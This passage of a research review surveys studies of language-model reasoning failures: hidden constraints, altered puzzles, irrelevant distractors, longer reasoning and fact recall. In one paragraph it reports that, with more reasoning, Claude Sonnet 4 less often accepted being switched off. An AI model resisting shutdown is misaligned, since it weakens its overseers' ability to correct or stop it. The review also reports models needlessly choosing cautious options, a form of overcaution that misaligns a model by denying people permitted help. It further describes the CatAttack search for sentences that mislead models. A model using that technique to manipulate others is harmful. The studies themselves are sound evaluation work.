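| Scope: the service is not on offer | tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the chosen means cannot do the job | carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition fails | driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The car wash question tests a presence constraint, the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on presence constraints ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A good score on one kind of constraint is weak evidence of a good score on another. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 99.4% on capability constraints but 60.6% on presence constraints.

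Accuracy also depended on how strongly the rest of the question suggested the wrong answer. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in three strengths. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% in the strongest version to 84.3% in the weakest. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that models noticed the constraint more often, because a model that overlooks it may still recommend driving when the car wash is two miles away.

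HOB also includes versions of the prompts without the constraint. Average accuracy was 73.9% on these versions, compared with 84.2% when the constraint applied. The difference suggests over-activation but doesn't establish it, because the two versions of a prompt often differ in other ways. In a check of 100 pairs, only four were worded closely enough for a strict comparison.

### Selectivity in ten models

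Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to make that strict comparison. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better option in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. That left 100 scenarios, whose two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

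In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times by choosing between two labelled options. Li and colleagues had preregistered the main analysis.

| Model | pA (ordinary accuracy) | pR (over-activation) | S | 95% interval for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.82–0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.75–0.89 |
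| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.72–0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.653 | 0.58–0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.56–0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.52–0.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.31–0.51 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | |

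Ordinary accuracy overstated how well all ten models did. Each model chose the cautious option needlessly more often than it missed a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by ordinary accuracy, with no errors, but fourth by selectivity, because it also chose the cautious option in 18% of the cases where it wasn't needed. GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

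The order of the top four models is uncertain because their intervals overlap heavily, and all four intervals include the human figure of 0.867. Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, which makes that figure too favourable to people, so a fair comparison would need new raters. At least four of five raters agreed on both versions of every scenario, so human selectivity could not fall below 0.6.

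Selectivity also weights both errors equally, though they aren't always equally serious. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but someone who walks to the car wash without the car can't wash it. For users who mainly want to avoid the second kind of error, Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on the constrained questions may matter more than its fourth place. Over-activation is a more serious error when the cautious option is expensive or slow.

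The ten models again missed constraints most often in the presence group, where their pA averaged 0.73, compared with 0.92 to nearly 1 for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option only 47% of the time on these questions. One scenario asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, and the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. This is true of the group, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the 16 presence scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. Over-activation was more general, occurring at similar rates for all five kinds of constraint.

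Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% when the question included a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's fabric, made almost no difference. Models that already scored near 100% had little room to improve.

An AI grader can make the over-activation error too. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the marking instructions named the constraint from the original version of the scenario, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the version without it as wrong. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it marked all 480 correctly. A careless grading prompt can therefore make a model appear to over-activate when it doesn't.

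CORE-100 covers a narrow range of behaviour. Its questions are in English, and an AI model drafted them, though people decided the right answers. Models must choose between two options, so they can't give the advice a chatbot might normally give, such as recommending walking and then adding a reminder about the car. The results apply to particular model versions from July 2026. They are evidence of what those models choose, not of the internal process behind the choice.

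### Can a better prompt fix it?

If a model can apply the constraint but tends to be carried along by the more obvious detail, an instruction to consider the goal first might help. Jo, an independent researcher who develops an interview-coaching product, tried this on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a distance of 100 metres and 20 runs for each prompt:

| Added to the question | Answers recommending driving |
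|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 30% |
| The role and a four-step reasoning procedure | 85% |
| The role, the procedure and the facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

The procedure, called STAR, required the model to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. The task step seems to have been decisive. In all 17 successful runs with the role and procedure alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described getting the person there. Telling the model where the car was parked helped much less than making it state the goal.

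In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo put the same procedure inside the coaching product's own prompt, which was over 60 lines long. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short prompt with STAR succeeded in all 100 runs of a follow-up check. Inside the long prompt, STAR succeeded in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

Jo's explanation is that the long prompt also contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. In one separate trial, the model first gave a short answer recommending walking, then worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. A language model produces text in order, so reasoning that comes after an answer can't change it.

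The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Jo did not test a long prompt without the answer-first instructions, so the prompt's length may also have mattered. Jo also did not ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without any added prompt, so it is hard to know how much of the perfect score was due to STAR. The runs had extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons before its visible answer may be less affected by an instruction about how the answer should begin.

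Both of Jo's studies used a single question to which the right answer is always to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. They gave four models three instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. After correction for multiple testing, only one of the 12 preregistered comparisons showed a statistically reliable improvement, with breaking the goal into steps and resources raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. The estimated effect was negative in six of the 12.

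Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions left its accuracy on the constrained questions almost unchanged and increased its over-activation by about five percentage points. On HOB, the same instruction had raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout's gain came from the prompts without a constraint. Its score on the constrained prompts, which the instruction was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

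A fourth instruction did more harm. It told the model to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place in the question was unavailable, and then to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because it began applying constraints that were absent. The experiment used only one wording of each instruction and covered four models, so a better prompt may exist. A test of any such prompt would need to include questions without the constraint as well as questions with it.

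### Impossible tasks presented as calculations

In the car wash question, at least one of the two options works. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible tasks. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each question adds numbers and practical details that make it look like an ordinary planning problem. A model passes only if it identifies the impossibility and does not then give a plan or calculation.

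Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models tested, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Models passed less often as the count of irrelevant numbers in a question rose. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to salience bias, in which conspicuous details lead a model to start calculating before it checks whether the task is possible.

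These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. While building the benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested each candidate question on a strong reasoning model. They kept the questions it failed and rewrote those it passed to make the problem less obvious. They also kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the benchmark contains far fewer than 1,145 independent situations.

Some models noticed the impossibility and helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0% of its answers, and noticed and declined in 27.1%. The paper's higher figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, leaves out the answers in which it declined. Explaining that a spoon has holes in it and then calculating how many trips the water will take resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the car wash question, so models can evidently mention a constraint without acting on it.

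Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked about the underlying fact again, without the surrounding task. The models answered satisfactorily in more than 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. The evidence is convincing for the answers they re-tested, in which the model had already mentioned the problem. It is weaker for the many answers in which the model never raised it.

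The study also found that a short instruction could raise the pass rate considerably in the two models tested. The most effective version told the model to check first whether the task was feasible. This result looks much more encouraging than those from CORE-100, but the pass rate covers only impossible tasks, so an instruction that made a model reject every request would score 100%. Until someone tries the same instruction on similar tasks that are possible, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to object.

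### Evidence from inside the models

A few experiments have looked for the constraint in a model's internal activity. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to detect from the internal activity of two models whether a question contained a hidden constraint. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The information was therefore present in some form, although the classifier may have relied partly on differences in wording between the two versions of a question.

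To test whether this information could change the answer, the researchers copied internal activity from a run in which the prompt stated the constraint into a run in which it did not. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had practically no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The two fairly small models thus made similar mistakes, apparently for different internal reasons, and nobody knows which of them the largest models resemble.

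The same paper reports that step-by-step prompts and longer reasoning greatly increased over-activation, which conflicts with the small effects measured on CORE-100. The two papers share three authors but used different questions, and the conflict is unresolved. For now, the CORE-100 result is the safer guide because it comes from closely matched pairs and from answers that a program could read without an AI grader.

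### Newer models

Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* repeated the car wash question in May 2026 with a distance of 100 feet, using the chat products that ordinary subscribers see. Of 51 runs, 21 failed outright. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended driving. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 failed with reasoning off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed either way. With reasoning off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word, so their failures hardly count as four separate observations.

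The results also depended on whether the user or the model set the amount of reasoning. In its default mode, which sets the amount automatically, Grok 4.3 reasoned for two seconds and failed. In Expert mode, it reasoned for 23 seconds and passed. But the largest Qwen model failed in all three of its modes, so more reasoning did not guarantee a pass. Horrocks tried each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

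New versions were not always better. Mistral's earlier default model answered correctly in two of three modes in March, but its replacement answered correctly in none. DeepSeek R1 improved between April and May. In April it reached the right answer in its reasoning trace, then abandoned it after treating the question as a riddle. In May it again identified the question as a riddle but kept the right answer.

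None of these tests includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They probably answer the original car wash question correctly, given their high scores on the easy questions that Google DeepMind set in November. But the question is now so well known that they could have learned the answer from their training data. A newly written pair of questions, one with a presence constraint and one without, would be a better test.

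A related problem persists in longer work. *FDE-Gym* (October 2026) benchmarks models on practical projects in which they can question the people they are working for. When given the project's rules at the start, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82. When they had to discover the rules by asking, their scores on the same 20 tasks fell by 0.28 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.39. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.51 to 0.15. Unlike the car wash question, these tasks involve rules that a model can't work out from common sense, so the drop also reflects how well it asks questions.

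## What happens when a familiar puzzle is altered or irrelevant text is added?

If someone changes a famous puzzle so that its usual solution no longer applies, a model may give that solution anyway. This can happen even when the puzzle states every condition, unlike the car wash question, where a short distance suggests a familiar answer and outweighs an unstated condition. In a test published in April 2025, DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% of a set of classic puzzles but only 23% of versions with a small, decisive change.

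The evidence on irrelevant text is more mixed. Models from 2024 made many mistakes when a school math problem contained an unnecessary remark, but a 2026 rerun found almost no effect from clearly irrelevant remarks. Adding a much-publicized sentence about cats did not measurably raise the error rate of the main model tested.

### A river crossing with one passenger

In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of the three. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings.

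If the question mentions only a farmer, a goat, and a boat with room for both, the farmer and goat can cross together. The table shows what happens to each step of the standard solution.

| Step of the standard solution | Purpose in the classic puzzle | Effect in the altered puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the goat across | Separates it from the wolf and the cabbage | Solves the puzzle |
| 2. Return alone | Fetches the next passenger | There is no other passenger |
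| 3. Take the wolf across | Moves the wolf | There is no wolf |
| 4. Bring the goat back | Keeps it away from the wolf | Undoes the solution |
| 5. Take the cabbage across | Moves the cabbage | There is no cabbage |
| 6. Return alone | Fetches the goat | Needed only because of step 4 |
| 7. Take the goat across | Completes the solution | Repeats step 1 |

A model that recites the standard solution therefore starts correctly but goes wrong at step 2, when it should have stopped. A child could solve the altered puzzle, but it is an edge case for a large model because the training data probably contains the classic puzzle and its seven steps many times, and the one-passenger version rarely or never.

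### Tests built from altered puzzles

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) is a collection of slight variations on well-known riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments, hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. One prompt changes the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the altered version the five are already dead, so pulling the lever would kill someone and save nobody. The collection was started in May 2024 and had reached version 0.3 by January 2025. Because the prompts are public, it is now more useful as a source of examples than for measuring models.

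*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) introduced a similar set, called Unpuzzles, of trivially easy versions of famous math and logic puzzles. Models that did very well on the originals tended to fail on the easy versions, but they could solve problems that required the same logic in a different situation, so a lack of ability can't explain the failures. The resemblance to the famous puzzles seems to cause them.

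*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the effect with RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set of 215 question pairs, 158 in text and 57 with an image. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles, mostly from online brain teasers and children's exercises, and altered them. Each altered version had to look almost the same as the original but need a completely different solution, so changing a number was not enough.

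In one original puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 also got the altered version wrong in English translation, but the translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which can also describe cars driving towards each other. The Chinese wording does not have this ambiguity.

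Yan and colleagues gave the text questions to 23 models five times each, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up experiment, described below, in which the prompt included a statement that the question was correct as written.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Altered puzzles, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
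| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The average drop was 52 points. Reasoning models did better than most other models on the originals but no better on the altered versions, and switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning barely changed its score on the altered versions.

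Models did especially badly on the 32 of the 158 altered puzzles that have no solution (o1 scored 13.75%). But these puzzles account for little of the drop. Without them, o1 would have scored about 34% on the altered puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

The image questions, many of which alter a well-known optical illusion, had a similar effect on some models. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91.2% on the originals to 17.9% on the altered versions, and o1's fell from 90.2% to 18.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on the originals but fell only from 57.5% to 33.7%. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were much more likely to name the famous illusion in their answers. Knowing where a picture came from helped models answer the original question but hurt them when the picture or question had changed.

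These scores are for models from early 2025, and the result tables have no human baseline, although people also fall for altered riddles. The best models of November 2026 almost always solved the logical deduction questions in Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions. That exam does not compare classic puzzles with altered ones, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have stopped reciting the classic answers.

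### A memorized solution or an assumed typing error?

The obvious explanation is that the model recognizes the puzzle and reproduces a memorized solution without checking that it fits. Another possible explanation is that the model is correcting for an apparent mistake, since people often misremember riddles. Given a river-crossing puzzle with no wolf, it may reasonably infer that the user forgot the wolf, and answer the famous version to help. A careful assistant would still mention that assumption.

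We can distinguish the two explanations by telling the model that the wording is deliberate. If it was correcting a supposed mistake, it should now answer the question as written, and its score should rise towards its score on the original questions. If it was reciting a remembered answer, the instruction should help much less.

Yan and colleagues did this in their follow-up, assuring the model that the problems were correct and telling it to "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem". Scores on the altered text puzzles rose by only 5 points on average, about a tenth of the gap. o1's rose by 11 points, a fifth of its gap, and GPT-4.5's score on the altered image questions rose from 17.9% to 40.7%. The assumption that a question contains a typing error may therefore explain a fair share of some models' failures, but apparently not most of them.

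Even these gains may overstate the role of assumed errors, because the instruction also made some models pedantic. For example, a model asked whether a game was fair might object that the question had not defined fairness. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. A model that objects more often will get more of the altered puzzles right without reading them any more carefully.

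Yan and colleagues also tried stronger hints. They showed each model the original puzzle and its solution as an example, and repeated the instruction to read literally. With this prompt, o1 scored 49.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.0%. Showing five other altered puzzles with their answers had a similar effect, raising o1 to 43.9% and DeepSeek-R1 to 27.8%.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about what happens during reasoning. They disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. In one question, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the task is to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. In the well-known birthday problem, the task is to find n, which is 23, and that takes some probability theory.

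The models typically began their responses by noting the resemblance to the paradox, then applied the complicated method it requires. When Gema and colleagues gave the models a fixed reasoning budget and added unrelated mathematical statements to the question, accuracy tended to rise, most of all for OpenAI's o3. The extra material apparently made the paradox harder to recognize. This is good evidence that recognition triggers the failure, but it does not show which of the two explanations is right, because a model has to recognize a puzzle before it can treat a change to it as a typing error.

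Recitation is therefore the better-supported explanation for the models of early 2025. But the instruction test has a weakness: the instruction does not say which condition has changed, so a model that overlooked the change would not know what to correct. Reading the reasoning traces would help distinguish the two explanations. If a model noticed the missing wolf and dismissed it as a slip, that would support the charitable explanation, while bringing in a wolf without comment would support recitation. Both checks would be easy to repeat on current models.

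### Irrelevant remarks in school mathematics

A distractor is text in a prompt that doesn't affect the right answer. The best-known experiment with distractors uses GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They then made another set, GSM-NoOp, by adding a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

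In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark as well |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
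| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason logically. They based this partly on the results with irrelevant remarks and partly on a smaller effect, that most models scored slightly lower on the new versions than on the 100 original problems.

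The smaller result has not held up well. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post by Ivanova and colleagues, points out that scores on 100 questions vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score has a standard deviation of four questions (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2), so any score from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable. The new versions could also involve harder arithmetic. One original problem has 62 toys, while its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. For the small model Phi-3.5 mini, the blog post estimates that the larger numbers alone would lower the chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's actual drop across all the problems was 5.9 points.

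*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, May 2026) repeated the comparison on 20 of the original models, allowing for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and in four of those the larger numbers accounted for it. The other 12 may still have dropped slightly, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop. But the comparison no longer supports a general claim about language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their differences would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they dispute those assumptions.

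None of this affects GSM-NoOp, where the drops were far too large to be chance. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a rerun in March 2026, argues that many remarks of the kind GSM-NoOp adds are ambiguous and that a sensible reader might act on them. Apple never released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the rerun used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable remarks, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was truly irrelevant and kept only 117.

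On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as Apple reported. On the 117 audited questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three models. The post concludes that Apple's findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published its paper, so the change must come from the questions, not from progress in the models.

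How convincing this result is depends on the audit. Some of the rejected remarks were clearly unsuitable, such as one that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which changes the total. But the audit also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the previous month, which most people would ignore. Such a strict filter may have removed many of the remarks that wrongly distract models, along with those that would puzzle anyone. Opus 4.6, acting as a second auditor, kept 36% of the questions, and even on that larger set no drop was statistically detectable.

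Ambiguity also doesn't explain the clearest errors reported in Apple's paper. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what the buyer should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. The errors across the full set of remarks in the 2026 rerun probably include both real mistakes of this kind and reasonable readings of unclear questions, in unknown proportions.

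### Does a sentence about cats cause errors?

The remarks added in GSM-NoOp are about the problem, but Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, searches for these sentences using a cheap model and then tests them on a more expensive one.

GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote each problem by adding text before or after it, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the result, and a third model checked the answer. The search found misleading versions of 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had originally solved, each within 20 attempts. DeepSeek R1 also answered 114 of these versions incorrectly. When people checked the successful cases, only about 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, so many of the apparent successes came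 from changing the question.

From the remaining cases, Rajeev and colleagues picked three additions that did not depend on the problem:

- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives
- a question asking whether the answer could be around 175.

They added each one to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those on the unaltered problems.

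| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 3.0 times (1.5% to 4.5%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 times | 1.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.83 times (2.8% to 8.0%) |

According to the paper's abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the table, however, there is no increase for DeepSeek R1 and an increase of about a quarter for the smaller model, which was trained on R1's outputs. The suggested answer had the largest effect on R1, but it is hardly irrelevant, because the model can infer from it what the user may expect.

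The headline tripling of errors also needs care because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the 1.5% baseline is the error rate of a single run, three independent runs with nothing added would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems, which is very close to the 4.5% in the table. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, compared with a measured 8.0%. The separate error rates for each added sentence are a fairer test, but with 225 problems and a baseline of 1.5%, a doubling means only three or four more wrong answers.

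The additions also made many answers longer. R1's answer more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%. Longer answers cost more and take more time, so this could matter even when the final answer is right. Some of these increases would have happened anyway, because answers to an unaltered problem also vary in length from run to run.

The closest evidence on models from 2026 suggests that plainly irrelevant sentences now do little harm. The audited remarks in the GSM-NoOp rerun had no detectable effect, and in the July 2026 tests of hidden constraints, a clause about the colour of a couch's fabric made almost no difference. Neither experiment used the CatAttack sentences. The SaliTrap results suggest that irrelevant numbers may be a bigger problem, because models may try to calculate with them.

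### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A reasoning model could use its extra reasoning to recognize and discard a distractor, or to find a use for it. Gema and colleagues built a set of tasks on which more reasoning made some models worse. They tested nine models from 2025 in two ways. In one, they asked the model to use a small or large amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

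| Task | What happened as reasoning grew longer |
|---|---|
| Count two objects, with irrelevant statements about probability | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. o3 was fairly stable. |
| Count two objects, with irrelevant computer code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% when asked to reason more. DeepSeek R1 was stable and o3 improved. |
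| Predict students' grades from their habits | Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. |
| Solve logic puzzles by combining many clues | All three models did worse in their longest answers. When asked to reason more, their results were mixed. |

The counting questions are simple. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add a few sentences about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. In their reasoning traces, models considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use all the information in the prompt. This approach helps with exam problems, where every number usually matters.

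The failure in the grading task is different because each listed habit could plausibly affect a student's grades. Without examples, longer reasoning gave Claude Opus 4 more chances to settle on weaker predictors. When the prompt included the habits and real grades of a few other students, the problem largely disappeared. In the logic puzzles, the longest traces contain tests of one hypothesis after another and repeated doubts about deductions that were already sound.

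Gema and colleagues also asked models questions with no correct answer, including whether they minded being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of replies that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. These figures measure the models' statements about themselves, and Sonnet 4's replies often expressed uncertainty about whether its stated preference was real.

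Comparing short and long answers does not establish that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already making them, as often happens. Asking for more reasoning is a better test of whether length itself does harm, and the drops in accuracy were smaller and less consistent in that test. The strongest evidence is from Claude Opus 4 on the counting tasks, where accuracy fell under both methods.

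The tasks were also designed to be unusual. The same study found that accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences added, stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on four established benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With distractors chosen to resemble useful material, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This supports the idea that distractors and long reasoning together reduce accuracy, but the cause is again uncertain.

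Higher effort settings usually raised scores in Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, but those questions were not designed to distract the model. A user whose prompt contains a lot of loosely related material has more reason to cut it than to lower the model's effort setting.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

Besides failing on altered puzzles and distractors, a model can fail when the same fact is asked for in a different way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, Google Research, February 2026) estimates how often a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge and how often from a failure to retrieve knowledge the model has.

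The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about the name. To find out whether it could recall the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two were differently worded versions of a question in the same direction as the text (where did Oasis first play?), and two were versions of the reverse question (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly in more than half of its eight attempts.

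The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% or 12% with it.

In this study, merely rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing its direction did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Some reports have described the finding less precisely, blaming wording or word order. Darth Sahara (2026), in *В Google выяснили, почему умные нейросети «тупят» на простых вопросах*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT, writes that the order of words in a question can completely block a model's access to a fact.

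The reversed questions were no harder when the model could choose from a list of answers. The model can evidently connect Oasis and the Boardwalk in either direction, but it has more trouble producing the name than recognizing it.

Recall depended more on how well known a fact was than on the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

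The finding about rewording is consistent with the earlier result that Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong answers more often when the wording changed, because Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance under each wording. If a new wording turns some right answers into wrong ones and about as many wrong answers into right ones, overall performance stays the same even though individual users get different answers.

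The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how the two are defined. A model counted as having stored a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks. Recall required success on all four questions, so a model that reliably answered three of them still counted as failing to recall the fact. The storage test also supplied a passage of about 100 words, which may sometimes have helped the model work out the missing name.

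Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. The facts needed no chain of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues think the text generated during reasoning mainly helps the model find what it has already learned. With reasoning on, GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

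## Do models notice when a question has no valid answer?

Models often notice that a question has no valid answer, but many answer it anyway. In experiments from early 2025, reasoning models wrote thousands of tokens about mathematics problems that lacked a necessary number. They often noticed early that the number was missing but did not settle on that conclusion.

Leading models now differ greatly in how readily they guess. On a test of factual knowledge in autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

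### Four reasons not to answer

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the question has no answer as it stands. It can be the right response for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different reply.

| Problem | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
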